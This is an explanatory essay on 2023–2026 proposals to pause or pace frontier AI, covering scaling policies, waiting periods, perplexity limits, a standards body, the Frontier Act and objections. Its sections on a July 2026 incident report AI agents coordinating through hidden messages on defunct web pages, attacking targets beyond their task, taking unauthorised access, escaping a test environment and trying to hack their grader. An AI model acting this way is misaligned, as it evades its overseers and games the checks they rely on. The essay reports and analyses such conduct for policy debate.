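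Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, made this objection central to *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Campos compared the policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation first decides how much risk is tolerable and then shows that its activity stays below that level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy described some dangers as "unlikely" without giving a number. Campos pointed out that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is very different from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

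A capability threshold does not specify how much risk is tolerable. ARC Evals suggested treating a model as dangerous if it could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing bioweapons as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of these graduates reached that level. Nobody can answer that question without a tolerable level of risk. He also wanted companies to search systematically for ways things could go wrong, because accidents such as Fukushima had surprised the people in charge.

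He most harshly criticized METR's exception for companies worried about reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". Any company could invoke it, since each thinks it is one of the good ones. He feared that governments would adopt weak policies and believe they had dealt with the danger, and he proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" instead.

Hubinger replied that he also thought the existing policies were insufficient. He and Campos disagreed about whether weak rules make better ones easier to pass. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give legislators many more chances, while Campos thought there might be too little time to correct a bad start.

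Some people still preferred the six-month pause. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that nobody's intuition was reliable enough to put the extinction risk from a tenfold increase in training compute below 1%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. A conditional commitment lets that increase go ahead unless a test fails. The fixed pause avoids relying on tests, but only for six months.

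### How the predictions of 2023 fared

Some of the hopes came true. METR had expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, and OpenAI published its first framework that December. The pauses of 2026 also show that a company can stop valuable work over missing safeguards, at least for a few weeks.

No government has taken Hubinger's next step of turning the policies into a law that requires a company to stop scaling after a failed test. In early 2025 another commenter on his post wrote that purely voluntary policies were not pauses done right, but that policies enforced through international regulation might be. Christiano and Karnofsky had said from the start that voluntary policies would not be enough.

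Later events have supported Campos's worry about exceptions. In its first policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In the second, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. The commenter who compared the first two policies also quoted a later interview in which Karnofsky said that RSPs were never mainly a promise to pause regardless of what others did. People who had welcomed RSPs as a kind of pause had been relying on a stronger commitment.

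His complaint about numbers also still applies. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it only requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document as its models approached the Critical thresholds.

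Hubinger left open how to test what a model will try to do, and researchers have yet to develop such a test. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had begun to require a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access.

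## The case for pacing frontier development

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to argue for limiting the rate of progress, because AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors. They wanted safety work to keep up with AI development even before anyone found a particular danger. A promise to stop after a failed test does not limit how fast a company moves before the failure.

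In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

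### What changed in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought that, if left unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's November finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress supports his claim of faster progress, but only for one company.

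His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models, coordinated in secret by leaving messages on defunct web pages and old wikis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

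The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the July attack, the agents cooperated on something nobody had ordered, which is evidence about what present models will try to do but can't confirm his forecast.

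Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down added a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers who used it well could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

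The argument explains why a month of alignment research is probably worth more now than in 2023. It is a weaker argument against the pause proposed in 2023, because alignment research was not the only possible use of the time. Governments could have written laws and worked out how to inspect AI companies without better models to study. The argument could also justify waiting too long, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. The best time to slow down is while models are advanced enough to learn from but still weak enough to contain, and nobody knows how long that will last.

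### Asking for brakes before using them

In late July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

That distinction helped to attract signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that people could sign without believing the time to slow down had come or agreeing on how bad the dangers were. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether or when slowing would be necessary, only that failing to plan for it would be negligent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, though OpenAI expected the need to arise "at some point in the future".

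The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, but they were a small minority of their companies' staff. In one count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Many employees may not have been asked to sign, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would object. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

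To work, a limit on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure progress, a rule for how much is too much, someone to check that companies obey, and someone to act if they don't. Each of the other 2026 proposals provides some of these.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*.

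The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as AI improved. Any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". This method picks out models by what they can do, unlike a threshold in FLOP. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the line would be exempt.

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* reported that testers would look for skills useful in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for deception and attempts to get around safety measures. If the tests proved reliable, a model would later have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that access to the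 American market was the only reason Hassabis gave for foreign companies to cooperate.

Most of Hassabis's plan concerns release, which comes too late to affect recursive self-improvement. A company could train a model, use it for months to build the next one, and submit the first for testing only when ready to sell it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, the body he proposes could also coordinate a slowdown in development if one became necessary, which makes his plan a form of pacing.

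### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

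Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. These evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and names METR as the kind of organisation that could do the work. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

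Inspectors need to be inside the company because much of what pacing would limit never leaves it. Someone who tests a released model cannot tell whether the company was already using it for research six weeks earlier. An embedded evaluator could check the records, which could give rivals some confidence that a company claiming to hold back really was. As Amodei describes the role, though, evaluators mainly check and report. Stopping a company that ignored them would require a law or an agreement with penalties.

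Antitrust law complicates the second step, and Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. But laws take time to pass, so he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime. Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

By 30 November Amodei was ready to outline a law. Two press accounts, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and, in Greek, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describe his five principles:

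1. Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period delays the use of a much more capable new model to improve future models.
5. The government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up.

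He wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules.

The power to block training when safeguards fall behind is close to the legally binding conditional commitment Hubinger hoped for in 2023. The waiting period is a newer idea, which Amodei intends as a principled line between ordinary help with AI research and full recursive self-improvement. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period considerably, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

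The rule slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Without it, a company could put a new model to work on its successor the day training ended, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. A 90-day wait limits the loop to about four generations a year, even if training takes no time, and a 60-day wait limits it to about six. During each wait, people can test the model before it has influenced anything else. They could presumably also use the model for alignment research, since Amodei's wording restricts only work on capabilities.

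A legislature would have to define "significantly higher". Otherwise, a company could reach the same level through a series of small upgrades, none of which triggered the wait. The legislature would also have to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in the training software is improving its successor's capabilities.

Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its own 14-day delay over time. He also said that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

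### Limiting how well a model predicts

Amodei's principles leave open how to measure capability. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If a passage has N tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

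log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average is −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. If better training raised the second and third probabilities to 50%, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

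OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists the scores from Pachocki's post. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
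|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, named in advance, in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of trouble. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

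He is in a hurry because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had given its models unsolved problems for over a year, and when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He says automation accounted for only a small part of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026, but that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

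Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared standards along the same lines, with the ability to monitor a model as the main test for passing the first threshold. It also proposed limits, which would change over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits go further than keeping development in step with safeguards, because OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

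A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, such as Yudkowsky's falling ceiling. Perplexity measures the result, so more efficient methods don't create a loophole. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Its biggest weakness is that it covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before it answers, which greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki admits this. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to catch such advances,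 but he does not say what those measurements would be.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies split text differently. If two models predict a file equally well, the logarithms might add up to −80 for both, but a model that splits the file into 100 tokens would score 0.80 and one that splits it into 80 longer tokens would score 1.00. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the file's length in bytes, which would solve this, but companies would still need a common test file. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because the model uses OpenAI's token system and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data.

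The scale also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Small differences in where developers set the limit could then have large effects. Developers also can't tell from a score which abilities come with it. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

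A binding limit might also give companies close to it a reason to fake a bad perplexity score. Companies have had little reason to do this until now, because they have tried to make perplexity as low as possible. To fake a bad score, a company could leave text that resembles the test out of its training data and improve its model in other ways. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice this.

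### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would let the government stop a particular company's work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. Larger developers would have heavier duties, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill's text sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the level in Sanders and Casar's proposed pause, and counts reinforcement learning as well as pre-training (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

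Under one bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security similar emergency powers and require developers to keep the means to slow or shut down their models.

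These measures are for emergencies, while Amodei's waiting period would apply to every much stronger model, dangerous or not. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difference. Under the Frontier Act, as interpreted in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a model that breaks out of its test environment would have to be reported even if it did no harm. But the Secretary could suspend development only if the risk was catastrophic and either present or impending, which is hard to show after an attack that did little damage.

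| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis's standards body** | Release in the United States | High scores on the body's benchmarks | Passing its tests | The body, once testing becomes compulsory |
| **Amodei's waiting period** | Use of a new model to improve future ones | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | The government, under a new law |
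| **Amodei's threshold rule** | Training or deployment | Capabilities passing a threshold ahead of safeguards | Better safeguards | The government, under a new law |
| **Pachocki's common limit** | Development beyond an agreed level | A model reaching that level | A milestone in monitoring | Not specified |
| **Frontier Act** | Development, release or internal use | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Expiry of the order, unless renewed | The Secretary of Commerce |

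In September, the Frontier Act was in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the act lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first. It would override some state laws, including safety rules in California and New York, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

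### Objections to pacing

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods still allow AI to improve itself too quickly. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Anthropic's own rule supports his point. Its 14-day wait allows up to 26 links in the chain a year, far more than any company manages now, so for now the rule is mainly a trial of the procedure. A 90-day rule would constrain companies sooner, and an agency could lengthen the wait. But a waiting period limits only the number of links, and AI could still accelerate if each link brought a larger improvement.

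Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that regulators do not know how to determine what a model might do, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on testing, including Hassabis's and Pachocki's. It applies less to the waiting period, which does not require anyone to show that a model is dangerous. However, the waiting period can also end without any evidence that the model is safe.

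The proposals also lack key numbers. Pachocki gave no first limit or starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He also did not settle on a milestone or say who would verify that developers had reached it, according to a Reuters report in International Business Times (2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*). Amodei offers a number of days but no capability thresholds. Supporters can answer that companies have to publish measurements before they can agree on a limit, and that OpenAI and Microsoft have begun publishing them. Mowshowitz thinks scores would be useful even if they could only be compared within one company at first, and he has urged Anthropic to publish its own or suggest a better measure. He acknowledges that securities law may prevent the company from doing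 so until mid-December because it has just sold shares to the public.

The two companies' ideas would fit together fairly well, because Amodei has people who could check Pachocki's measure. Pachocki has nobody to do that, and Amodei hasn't chosen a measure of his own. Neither company can compel a rival to take part. A law could, but President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

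Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that a company racing to the front makes everyone else race too. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy also works from second place, as Amodei says, so it doesn't justify trying to lead. In defence, Amodei cites Anthropic's record, which he says includes giving up revenue and large parts of its lead for its mission.

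Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some of their work, but both have continued to release their most advanced models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In October, Anthropic was lobbying for a bill that would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and only after the Commerce Department had persuaded a federal judge. A spokesperson called these "sensible policies", but they are much weaker than what Amodei proposed a month later.

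Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the ideas in Amodei's second essay but does not believe that Anthropic will fight for them. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the framework as possible a top priority. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

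## The case against slowing AI on purpose

Many people would oppose such a bill even if Anthropic fought hard for it. Some think AI is less dangerous than its developers claim, while others think slowing it down would make it more dangerous or give somebody too much power. Opponents also point to the lives that new medicines could save sooner, and to the risk that the United States would lose its lead over China. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the rest, and some apply to a halt but hardly at all to pacing.

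### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society can adapt to AI without drastic limits on its development. A company that buys access to a better model still has to build products around it, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators. Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test scores partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

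Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and propose to deal with misuse through resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put most defences at the places attackers target, because the purpose of a request to a model is often unclear. A persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or the start of a fraud.

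| Danger | Limit on the model | Defence they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent email** | Train the model to refuse | Email filters, browser warnings, staff training |
| **Hacking** | Restrict models that find software flaws | Give defenders the same models, and pay people who report flaws |
| **Biological weapons** | Restrict models that know biology | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, and track dangerous materials |

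Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that programs which find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years. Defenders adopted these programs, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was so insecure that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

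They call policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", and think such policies would delay its spread by a few months at most, because the methods are widely known and rivals catch up quickly. Restrictions would also leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of products relied on one model, a single flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A society that relied on restrictions would also have few other defences if someone stole a model's weights.

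Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They think an AI that followed orders too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. For example, an owner would shut down a robot that stole paperclips because the owner wanted them quickly. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI, similarly objected that the 2023 pause letter neglected present misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

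The main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and emerge with abilities that make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts irrelevant. Slow adoption by hospitals would do little to prevent this, because an AI company can use its own model for research immediately. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though it adds that full self-improvement is not inevitable. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged in May 2026 mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

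The Hugging Face attack weakens their account of misalignment, which assumes that people give an AI more access as it proves reliable. During a test, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. The attack also weakens their complaint that limits punish toolmakers for the crimes of others, since the developer's own system did the damage. However, it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

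Their argument counts mainly against a halt. They consider testing before release fairly mild and think it can give defenders time to prepare. They also favour transparency and incident reports, and embedded evaluators could provide much of this. They would object more to a government licence for each model. They concede that the US government is bad at building resilience, which is a reason to want extra months to build it.

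### Would a pause make AI less safe?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who feared sudden jumps in AI capability, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, partly by harming alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test and correct it repeatedly. A pause in 2023 would have limited this work to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

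She treated the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments. She wrote that MIRI, then a leader in the field, had since admitted that its efforts failed. The methods that helped, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, also made the models more useful. She therefore doubted that alignment research could make good progress while capabilities work stopped.

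Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain. Training adjusts all the weights to improve the model's score, so she thought it would almost certainly remove a secret plan to kill people, since such a plan would not improve the score. A commenter replied that planning and gaining power could help with many tasks, and that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. The agents that tried to hack their grader in July 2026 make the commenter's worry more credible, because training rewards whatever raises the score, including undetected cheating.

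Amodei's explanation of why he rejected a pause in 2023 supports Belrose's view of that period. But it weakens her case against stopping now, because researchers could learn much more from current models during a halt than they could have from the models of 2023.

Belrose's argument barely counts against pacing. She wanted each new AI to be only modestly more powerful than the last, so that people could use well-tested models to help align the next one. Amodei's waiting period would leave time for that testing. Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, for instance by creating an overhang. METR's November finding about Anthropic's faster progress makes that assumption less certain.

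Her other main argument was that a pause would move work to less careful people. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for foreign companies. Other governments would try to attract these researchers. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of the 2023 debate, describes a related worry that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause.

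A commenter on Belrose's essay suggested that a national pause could be a stop-gap on the way to international rules. Belrose replied that no one was entitled to assume the rules would follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if they didn't. Her question is a fair one for any limit that covers only some countries, including a pacing law. But a company has more reason to leave a country over an indefinite ban than over a 60-day wait. No country has imposed either, so we can't tell from the events of 2026 how many companies would leave.

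Belrose also put the burden of proof on people who want a pause, because societies do not pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's guest post on LessWrong answered that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. If the risk from AI is significant, the way societies treated safer technologies like kitchen appliances isn't much of a guide to whether they should pause AI.

### The power to stop research

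Belrose later added that she would oppose even an effective worldwide pause. She thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely, and she considered such tyranny itself an existential catastrophe.

Enforcement would also become harder each year. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. A training run that cost $1.6 billion at the start of a ban would then cost $100 million, even if algorithms had not improved. Many more organisations could afford it, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

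Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. They expect that a government trying to keep dangerous AI scarce would extend its controls from company releases to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then perhaps to published research and the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop.

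They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that companies build in access for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Officials may be slower to give up control of AI if it makes them far more powerful. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), thinks states will take control of frontier AI whatever anyone writes about it. He fears this will leave it with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

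A president with the power to block any model could use it against a company that had annoyed him, and events in 2026 strengthened this objection. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as an example of official control over AI companies. In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

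But an unregulated race can concentrate power too. If one company built superintelligence first, its executives might have more power than any inspector. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard accused Anthropic of using its top model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. Howard proposed that anyone who wanted to slow self-improvement should bar the leading company from using its best model for such research and give everyone else access. He himself would rather open up self-improvement than slow it.

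The danger of tyranny therefore counts most against an indefinite worldwide halt, which requires the most intrusive enforcement. Pacing requires less intrusive enforcement. Embedded evaluators don't need the power to stop anyone, and a waiting period ends automatically unless an agency extends it. Amodei's proposal to let governments block training is more worrying. The weaker bill Anthropic supported in October includes a requirement to persuade a judge, which would be a useful protection against abuse even though it slows action under the bill.

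### Rules that protect the leaders

A day after Amodei called for pacing in September, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused him of seeking "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Suppose a rule required every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits. That would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, so the large company might welcome the rule.

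Critics made the charge again after Anthropic listed its shares in November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at more than $1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, an opinion column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Charles Wilcox (2026) argued that Anthropic casts suspicion on open-weight rivals because its business depends on keeping its own models closed and expensive. The Chinese newspaper Global Times had already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

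Anthropic has financial reasons both to want limits and to resist them. According to Matt Scherer's *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (2026), it has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of them extending into the 2030s. A company with such commitments would benefit from rules that held back cheaper competitors but suffer from rules that delayed its own next product. The Korea Times' opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggested that shareholders could push for independently audited safety controls. They could also push for faster growth.

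The best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is to examine whom each rule would burden. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would mainly restrict whoever has the best model, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models fall below his threshold. Requiring approval before release deserves more suspicion. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so regulators may demand more proof from open-weight developers than from a company that can switch its model off.

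Capture is therefore a serious objection to some forms of pacing, but a weak one to the halt that Sanders and Casar propose, which would stop Anthropic's and OpenAI's most valuable work. A halt that let companies keep selling their existing models would still protect those with the best models from better ones. The listing gave Anthropic's leaders more money to protect, which makes it fairer to question their motives. But their October lobbying for a weak bill looks at least as much like an effort to protect the company's own freedom as to shut out rivals.

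### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump explained his opposition to a slowdown to reporters in Ireland on 13 September. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he thought winning would also help to deal with the risks. He said "we can put guardrails", without naming any, and predicted that AI would do much more good than harm.

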